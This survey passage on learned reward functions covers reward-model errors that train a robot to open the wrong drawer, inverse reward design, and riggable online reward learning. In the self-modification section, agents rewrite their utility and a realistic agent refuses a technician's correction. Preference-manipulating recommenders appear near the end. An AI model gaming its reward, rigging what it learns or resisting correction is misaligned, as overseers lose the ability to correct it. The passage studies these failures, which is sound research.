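*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces how such a mistake in the reward model affected a robot's behaviour. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

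The arm's policy had first learned from demonstrations. The researchers then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The reward was the probability that the arm had done the task, which Robometer estimated from eight images. As a control, they trained the same policy with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had really opened, which the simulator records. The table shows the results of five training runs with each reward, tested on 512 starting conditions.

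| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by at least as much, and its small increase in wrong-object failures could be chance. Only the reward changed, so it must have caused the difference. RoboReward led to the same problem, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

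An engineer who made the usual checks would probably have approved the reward model. Two such checks are whether success increases during training, which it did, and whether the reward model can tell successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure from the original policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involves the wrong object, the figure is only 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The overall figure is higher because most failed attempts hardly moved any drawer, and those are easy to recognise.

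Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task the instruction described but not which drawer it named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the scores for the same recordings dropped almost to zero. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer.

The mistake also affected when episodes ended. Robometer's developers recommend stopping an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer experiments, the estimate crossed this threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. Training with the developers' full method, which includes this stopping rule, again increased both successes and wrong-object failures.

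Luo and colleagues then ran some of the trained policies on a real robot arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures made up 8 per cent of trials before the training, 24 per cent after training on Robometer's scores and 10 per cent after training on true completion. Success rose from 11 per cent to 18 per cent with Robometer's scores and to 20 per cent with true completion.

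This study used the same camera, cabinet and reward model before and after training, so it does not show what happens when sensors change. Robometer misperceived the scene from the start, and training shaped the robot's behaviour around that error. A new camera could introduce a similar error, and the drawer experiment suggests that if the robot kept training, its behaviour would come to reflect that error too.

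### Why success and failure rose together

Engineers commonly limit how far training may take a policy from its starting point, so that it does not forget what it already does well. If this limit takes a standard form (a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence), there is an exact formula for the best policy. It multiplies the original frequency of each attempt by its exponentiated reward. When all attempts with the same outcome $c$ earn the same reward $r(c)$, the new share of that outcome is

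$$p_{\text{new}}(c) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(c)\, e^{r(c)/\beta}}{\sum_{c'} p_{\text{old}}(c')\, e^{r(c')/\beta}}$$

The temperature $\beta$ determines how strongly the reward affects the policy. The policy hardly changes when $\beta$ is high, and it concentrates more on whatever scores best as $\beta$ decreases.

The table applies the formula to the original shares in the drawer task, with a temperature of 0.5 and illustrative scores. (Robometer's measured averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.)

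| Outcome | Old share | Score | Multiplier $e^{r/0.5}$ | Old share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Opens only the upper drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.52 | 23% |
| Fails in another way | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 46% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes much more common even though it scores less than opening the right one, because it only has to score above the average. The average here is about 0.35 because most attempts achieve very little. If the reward model gave the wrong drawer a score of 0.2, like any other failure, the new shares would be 36, 11 and 53 per cent.

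The relevant average depends on which behaviours the policy can substitute for one another. Luo and colleagues showed this with a task in which the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a second cube. The original policy chose between the cubes mainly by their position, so stacking the wrong cube replaced stacking the right one. Robometer's scores also depended on the cubes' positions. Before training, the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

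Stronger optimisation can produce a worse result. In another version of the drawer experiment, the researchers trained the policy only to choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that start the arm's movements, and it came to rely on the patterns with the highest scores. Robometer gave some wrong-object failures the highest scores. In one such run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that an engineer tracking the success rate would at least have noticed.

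### Removing the misleading part of the picture

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without retraining Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and used Robometer to score the new images. An arm that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

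Three policies trained on these scores reached 31.3 per cent success and 16.0 per cent wrong-object failures, nearly the same as policies trained on true completion. On the real robot, wrong-object failures fell to 11 per cent, and success was no lower than with the other Robometer policies. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudge the other drawers.

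The repair works only if training takes place in a simulator, which tracks every object's position and can move objects back. In effect, the repair uses the true state to correct a reward computed from images. It also assumes that the robot should leave the other objects alone, so it would not suit an instruction such as "tidy the desk".

The researchers also propose that, before training, engineers run the original policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes and check whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they compete with. This check gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. It needs only labels and scores, so an engineer could repeat it after fitting a new camera. But engineers can label only the failures they have thought of, and a new camera may cause unexpected ones.

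### Small errors and large losses

In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. This seems to support the common practice of choosing the reward model with the smallest error. But they measured policies by success rate, which also improved in the drawer experiment while the robot was learning to open the wrong drawer.

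Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a learned reward function can have a low training error and still lead to high regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return. For example, suppose a robot vacuum has 1,000 ways to spend an afternoon, and a reward model scores 999 of them perfectly. The best of these is worth 0.9. The remaining one is to empty the dust bin onto the carpet and clean it up again, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 1. If the test data contain all 1,000 equally often, the average error is only 0.001. But a robot that maximises the score will empty its bin onto the carpet, and its regret will be 0.9.

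A reward model's average error depends on how often each behaviour occurs in the data, but training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest. More data of the same kind may not help, because behaviour that the model overrates may be very rare until a policy is trained on its scores.

### Rewards that cannot teach a beginner

In the comparison method, the reward model and a policy often learn side by side, with the policy producing new clips for people to compare. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the policy's success at the task shows that the reward model has captured the goal. They froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

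One of their tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A program compared clips of the runner according to the true reward. When the original policy practiced for 8 million steps instead of 1 million, it ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model ran worse. The researchers suspect this happened because, with more practice between comparisons, nearly all the clips showed a good runner, so the reward model learned little about how a beginner stumbles.

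A smaller example shows the mechanism more clearly. An agent in a two-room world earned its true reward by staying in the inside room. The original policies rarely left it, so the reward model had little information about the other room and sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. The original policies never found these high scores, but some of the new policies did, and they went to the other room and earned almost no true reward.

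Rohde and Di Paolo's light seeker had a similar problem, since its value signal was reliable only for the behaviour that had evolved alongside it. Neither case involves a change of sensors, but such a change can cause the same problem. A robot with a new camera often needs a new policy, and while learning it the robot will make clumsy movements that the old policy no longer produced. A reward model may misjudge these movements even if it interprets the new images perfectly.

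McKinney and colleagues found one remedy that worked in the two rooms, which was to train five reward models on different samples of the comparisons and average their scores. An accidental mistake in one model is less likely to appear in all five, so the false rewards in the outside room became smaller, and every new policy did at least as well as the original. Both environments were very simple, and the researchers warn that the remedy may not work at a larger scale. Averaging also cannot remove a mistake that all the models share, such as a preference for boxed answers when every correct answer in the data is boxed.

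## Does uncertainty about the reward protect an agent?

A frozen reward model gives every clip a single score, even a clip unlike anything in its training data. An agent could instead assign probabilities to many possible reward functions. Where their scores differ, it could act cautiously or ask a person. This might help when perception changes, because the scores may well differ most on unfamiliar input.

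### Dewey's value learners

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this kind, called value learners. A value learner has a set of utility functions, each of which scores whole histories of actions and observations. The agent uses its experience as evidence about which function is right, and chooses the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a possible complete history, $P(h \mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes action $a$, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function given that history.

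An essay on the forum LessWrong, *value learners and wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose the drone assigns a 60 per cent probability to the owner wanting it at work. Delivering to the right place has a utility of 1 and any other delivery has a utility of 0, so flying straight to the workplace has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can message the owner first, and the delay reduces the utility by 0.1, asking has an expected utility of 0.9. The drone will therefore ask, although nobody specified a reward for asking.

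The designers still have to write $P(U \mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence, and the agent never revises it. A value learner thus has learned values but a fixed way of learning them. The rule also takes observations as its input. If a fault in the drone's software turns the reply "home" into "work", the drone will become certain of the wrong utility function and stop asking. (An agent may also be able to steer what it learns towards a utility function that is easy to satisfy.)

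### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same idea to rewards that people write by hand. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. The method has five steps:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward that works well in a training environment.
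2. The robot calculates how it would behave there under the proxy, and counts the features of that behaviour, such as steps on grass.
3. It calculates how good this behaviour would be under each candidate for the true reward.
4. It raises the probability of candidates that would make the proxy a good choice.
5. In a new environment, it chooses a plan that is acceptable under all the likely candidates.

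In the paper, a reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature. If $\tilde\phi$ is the list of average feature counts from step 2, the probability of a candidate $w$ after seeing the proxy $\tilde w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability, and $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the exponential term over every proxy the designer could have written, which prevents a candidate from gaining probability just by scoring all behaviour highly.

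If the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava, the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every possible proxy, so the weight on lava has no effect on the exponential or on $\tilde Z(w)$. Even if the designer's proxy gives lava a weight of 0, the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before seeing the proxy, because any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in training.

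Uncertainty about the reward does not protect the robot by itself. Suppose a short route to the target takes six steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten steps without lava. Each step reduces the reward by 1, and the robot considers three equally likely weights for lava.

| Extra reward per lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
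| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average over the candidate rewards drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average over many rewards is the same as planning with one average reward. Uncertainty changes such a robot's behaviour only if it can learn more about the reward before committing to a plan, as the drone could by sending a message. Their robot cannot ask anyone, so it plans for the worst case among a sample of likely rewards.

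### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with a target. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava, which the designer had not thought of. The researchers measured how often the robot entered the lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate detector for each terrain, including lava. A robot that optimized the proxy reward as written could drive through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design treated the proxy's weight on lava as uncertain and went around it.

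Another version gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The training environment could not show which sensor's readings the designer had meant to reward. The cautious robot therefore went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector. It received 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains. That reward also gives lava an arbitrary score. Many other linear rewards fit the familiar terrains about as well but give lava quite different scores, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids it. The results were similar to those in the simpler versions.

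Both robots did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and then rewarded the labels. The classifier had to give lava one of the three labels, and had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design also became harder, because the robot had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that could imitate the classifier and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

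The version with raw numbers resembles a change in perception, but it changes only the terrain, not the sensor. A new camera could make every cell look unfamiliar, instead of one in twenty, and leave the robot with no route it could treat as safe. If the designers set the reward of the starting position to zero under every candidate reward function, such a robot tends to stay where it is, which in a vacuum cleaner would be harmless but would leave the floor uncleaned.

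Crossed wires are a harder case because all the readings look familiar. Suppose the corridor agent considers two candidate rewards, one for pressing the plate and one for the reading "right end". The two always agreed in training, so both remain likely. After the swap, no cell satisfies both, so the worst-case reward is zero everywhere and the agent has reason to ask for help. But if all its candidates depend on the reading, it will go to the wrong end without asking. Its uncertainty helps only if at least one candidate uses a measurement the swap did not affect.

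Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Planning for the worst case depends on an arbitrary zero point. If the designers define the features so that one action scores 0 under every candidate reward function, the robot will choose that action unless another scores above 0 under all of them. In the researchers' tests, the best zero point was the robot's average behaviour in training. The researchers suspect this worked because the test maps resembled the training maps, and a new camera could remove that resemblance.

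### A robot with a reason to ask

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. The person knows the reward function, whereas the robot knows only how likely each possible reward function is and has to infer the right one from what the person does. Both receive the person's actual reward. The robot therefore benefits from asking a question whenever the answer could raise that reward by more than asking lowers it, and the person benefits from teaching the robot. The robot's objective, to maximise the person's reward, stays fixed while it learns what the person wants. For example, it should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself.

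In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies and then a robot makes many more. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot will conclude that staples matter much more and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth only 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. A person who knows how the robot learns therefore shouldn't always act as they would alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to larger problems and to people who don't act perfectly rationally.

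### When the robot misunderstands the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does what is best under that estimate. If its model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes.

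This advantage can disappear if the model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a robot vacuum's model includes dirt and battery use but not noise, and the owner tells it to stay out of the nursery until the afternoon. The order isn't optimal under any weighting of dirt and battery use, so the robot treats it as a mistake and vacuums the nursery while the baby is asleep. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features leaned towards obedience, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

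Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that estimates preferences in one common way should nearly always agree with an order if it has seen only that one, because some set of preferences usually makes that order the best action. The robot can obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have chosen the same action based on each order alone. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

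A robot can also be wrong about how people make decisions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which of these errors are harmless. No such error is harmless if the robot assumes that people always act optimally. If it assumes that people choose with some randomness, it can still learn a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. But errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are not harmless under any of the standard models.

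For example, in the earlier choice between one crumb in 2 steps and a pile worth three crumbs in 20, an owner who discounts with $\gamma = 0.9$ prefers the single crumb. A robot that assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ can explain this choice only by concluding that the pile is worth less than 1.2 crumbs. It will then undervalue piles even when they are close.

Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward. Psychologists have also found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant discount factor does. Someone who discounts hyperbolically might prefer £50 today to £60 tomorrow, but £60 in 31 days to £50 in 30.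 *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that the behaviour of such people generally does not reveal enough to identify the right policy.

These theorems show what can go wrong across a wide range of possible rewards, but designers sometimes know enough to exclude the bad cases. For example, if they know that only one event earns any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

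### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot cannot learn both what people want and how they make decisions from their behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward $R$, there is a planner for which $p(R) = \pi$. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

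An owner who vacuums every Saturday, for instance, fits all of these descriptions:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| Clean floors | Sensibly |
| Dirty floors | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | Vacuums on Saturdays regardless |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Sensibly |

More observation does not help to choose between the four descriptions, because they can all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Choosing the simplest one, as scientists often do in such cases, does not help either, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true description is probably longer than some of the absurd ones, because it has to include people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, people changed how much they would pay for goods after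 thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about simplicity depends on the language of the descriptions, since someone could invent a language in which the true description is very short. But they would need to know which description is true to choose that language.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their own theorem by pointing out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and designers could build these assumptions into a robot. Inverse reward design already does something similar by assuming that designers choose rewards that work well in training. Economists face the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that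 choices do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together without further restrictions. Researchers who already know the reward can use a person's choices to study their beliefs, as with a player serving in a match who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

The theorem therefore does not rule out learning values from behaviour, but the agent must make assumptions that the behaviour cannot confirm. These assumptions are a fixed part of its value specification, even if the agent remains uncertain about the reward.

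### When every candidate is wrong

Bayesian updating divides probability among the candidate reward functions the designers supplied. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down because they want cups kept close to the table, but none of the robot's candidates includes distance from the table. Suppose the robot considers two candidates equally likely, and the push has a probability of 0.001 under one and 0.003 under the other. Bayes' rule then makes it 75 per cent confident in the second, although both explain the push badly.

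To address this, Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate how well any of its candidates explains the person's input. If $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of an input $u$ under candidate $\theta$, their model is

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u)}$$

When $\beta$ is high, people nearly always choose inputs with a low cost. When $\beta$ is zero, all inputs are equally likely and give no information about $\theta$. Other methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this robot estimates it from the input. A push that fits none of the candidate objectives lowers the estimate, so the robot changes its beliefs about the objective only a little.

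The method can still fail if a wrong candidate fits the input by chance, which becomes more likely as designers add candidates. The robot may then need many varied corrections before it can detect that no candidate fits them all. Milli and colleagues advise including extra features, which makes the set of candidates more likely to contain the right reward but also makes it harder to notice when the right reward is missing.

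A change in perception can also remove the right reward from the set of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would represent the designer's wishes well. A robot that switched from terrain detectors to colours could therefore lose the right candidate, although the designer still wanted the same thing. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates can include rewards the designer could not have written. This allows a richer set, but designers still have to define it in terms of some description of the world.

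### Uncertain rewards for language models

Developers of language models use a simpler kind of reward uncertainty to steer policies away from answers that a reward model overrates. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes a remedy called pessimism, which lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. The paper proposes replacing the reward model's single score with a probability distribution over scores and uses that distribution to derive an adjusted reward for training.

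According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, most researchers estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models, as McKinney and colleagues did, and measuring how much the models' scores differ. Suppose three models all score answer A at 0.7 and score answer B at 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2. B has the higher average, 0.8, but training on the lowest score favours A.

Some measures of uncertainty fail to detect unfamiliar input. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) separates ambiguity in the human data from the reward model's uncertainty. People will disagree about whether a joke is funny however many ratings a developer collects. A reward model may also be uncertain about an answer in a language it has rarely seen, and more data would reduce that uncertainty. Some reward models predict only how much human ratings vary, so their uncertainty estimates could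 be low for an unfamiliar answer. Bayesian reward models instead keep a probability distribution over the network's weights, which is meant to capture what the network has not learned.

Researchers have also built these estimates into policy training, as *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) does with groups of reward models or with prompts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), another survey, reports that groups of reward models are generally more robust than single ones but remain vulnerable to mistakes that the models share.

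This evidence mainly concerns answers that change as the policy learns. It does not show that pessimism helps when the input changes for another reason, such as a new camera or new transcription software. Reward models trained on the same images may all make the same errors on images from a new camera, and a pessimistic method would then treat their agreement as certainty. A more direct remedy, described in the survey, is to keep collecting data and updating the reward model while the policy trains.

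## What goes wrong when values can be revised, and who should revise them?

A reward model that engineers keep updating can correct mistakes that a frozen one would repeat. But the updates then depend on data that the agent's actions affect. The agent may get more reward by steering the updates towards a reward that is easy to get than by doing what people want. The people who supply the data can also change their minds, sometimes because the agent influenced them.

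### An agent that chooses its evidence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal.

In a household version, a robot vacuum has time for one job and must find out whether its owners, Ann and Ben, want the hall or the stairs done. The hall is easy and would earn it 10 points. It can manage only a few of the stairs, which would earn it 2. Its designers define the right job as the one named by the first person it asks. The robot already knows that Ann will name the hall and Ben the stairs, so it asks Ann and earns 10 points.

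Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable, because the agent can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. For an exact definition, let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the rule gives to the reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and riggable otherwise.

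A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions cannot change. The history then matters only as evidence about those facts. If $\mu$ stands for a possible environment, the condition is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Whether the robot's rule meets these conditions depends on what the robot believes about its owners. The table shows the reward it expects from asking each owner.

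| What the robot believes | Ask Ann | Ask Ben | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann will name the hall and Ben the stairs | 10 | 2 | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to name either job, whatever the other says | 6 | 6 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either job is equally likely | 6 | 6 | Uninfluenceable |

If the owners always agree, the robot can ask either one to learn which job is right. If their answers are independent, they may disagree, and which job counts as right then depends on whom the robot asks. The robot cannot exploit this to raise its expected reward, because it doesn't know the answers beforehand.

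Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent that can choose how much it finds out about its environment still cannot choose what it will find on average. But an unriggable process can still be influenceable, and Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions, so that it earns 1 if its side loses. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

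As a partial converse, Armstrong and colleagues can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same behaviour, if they can enlarge the set of possible environments and choose new reward functions. However, a new reward function may be one that nobody asked for. When Ann and Ben answer independently and both name the hall, the substitute is one and a half times the hall reward minus half the stairs reward, which neither owner requested.

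### Asking too much and asking too little

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid of 12 squares that contained a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the career named by whichever parent it asked first, and counted half of each reward until it had asked. A second agent used the uninfluenceable rule that the right career is the one its mother would name if asked. The table gives each agent's reward under the second agent's rule.

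| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks its father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent knows what its mother will say but must go and hear it before the banker's reward fully counts. This detour makes it worse off under both reward functions. In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. The money is worth 5 to it as long as it doesn't ask, so it avoids asking. Someone who saw only the agent's own estimate of its reward, 4.9, would think it was doing better than the second agent.

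The second agent's rule removes the incentive because it refers to an answer the agent cannot affect. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to a reward written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own reward. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that would have been there had nobody switched it on, changing the paper achieves nothing.

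The robot vacuum's designers could define the right job as the one Ben would have named if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot knows that job is the stairs, so it can expect only 2 points, and asking Ann no longer helps.

The drawback of this protection is that if Ann and Ben later agree that Ann should decide, the rule cannot take their agreement into account. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance.

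### When an agent would change its own goal

An agent might also be able to rewrite its utility function directly, without going through its owners. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether the agent types that command depends on how it evaluates the future.

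Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function now and $u_{k+1}$ the one it will have after step $k$. The agent can add up its discounted utilities in either of these ways:

$$\text{present values: } \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k) \qquad\quad \text{future values: } \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges the future by the values it will have then. A realistic agent judges by its present values and foresees that a modification will change its behaviour. An ignorant agent also judges by its present values, but expects its behaviour to stay the same after any modification. Suppose the chess agent currently earns an average of 0.5 per step and would stop trying to win after the change.

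| Agent | Expected utility per step if it keeps its goal | If it changes its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Change |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. It is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its behaviour just as good by its original standard. Hibbard had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a definite gain, and Everitt and colleagues removed that condition.

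The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to its inputs. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that tells it whether it has won. The proofs also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, which is rarely true of a real program.

A realistic agent seems the safest of the three when its goal is right, but when its goal is wrong, it has a reason to refuse correction. Suppose the corridor agent with crossed sensor wires has settled at the left end, where its sensor reports "right end", and a technician offers to replace the sensor reward with the plate reward. Over the next ten steps, the agent would collect 10 points of sensor reward if it refused and none if it accepted, because accepting would lead it to walk to the other end. A realistic agent would therefore refuse if it could, although accepting would raise the designer's score from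 0 to 8. A hedonistic agent would also refuse, because it expects only 8 points under the new reward, but it would accept if the technician doubled the points for the plate.

Neither agent gives any weight to the fact that the technician is right. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that realistic agents will resist correction. They add that if learning works by replacing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. (An agent that only updates probabilities over rewards, under a single fixed objective, has no such reason to stop.)

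### People whose preferences change

Uninfluenceable learning and realistic agents both use a standard that the agent can't influence, but what people want can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice, for health reasons, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier instruction or her later one. It may also influence which preference she holds, because soothing her worries about her health might satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well.

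Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a variable $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the rest of the world, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

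In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first dose at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further dose at +100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will convert him, because one dose at −100 and nine at +100 add up to 800 points over ten steps. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained on clicks have this kind of objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

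Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but not if he started out as a conspiracy theorist. The system would then keep him a conspiracy theorist, and would convert him back if he stopped believing. Retraining the reward model every month might not help, because Bob would tell the engineers each time that he wants more of the same.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also give them a life they hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

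The paper compares eight objectives.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
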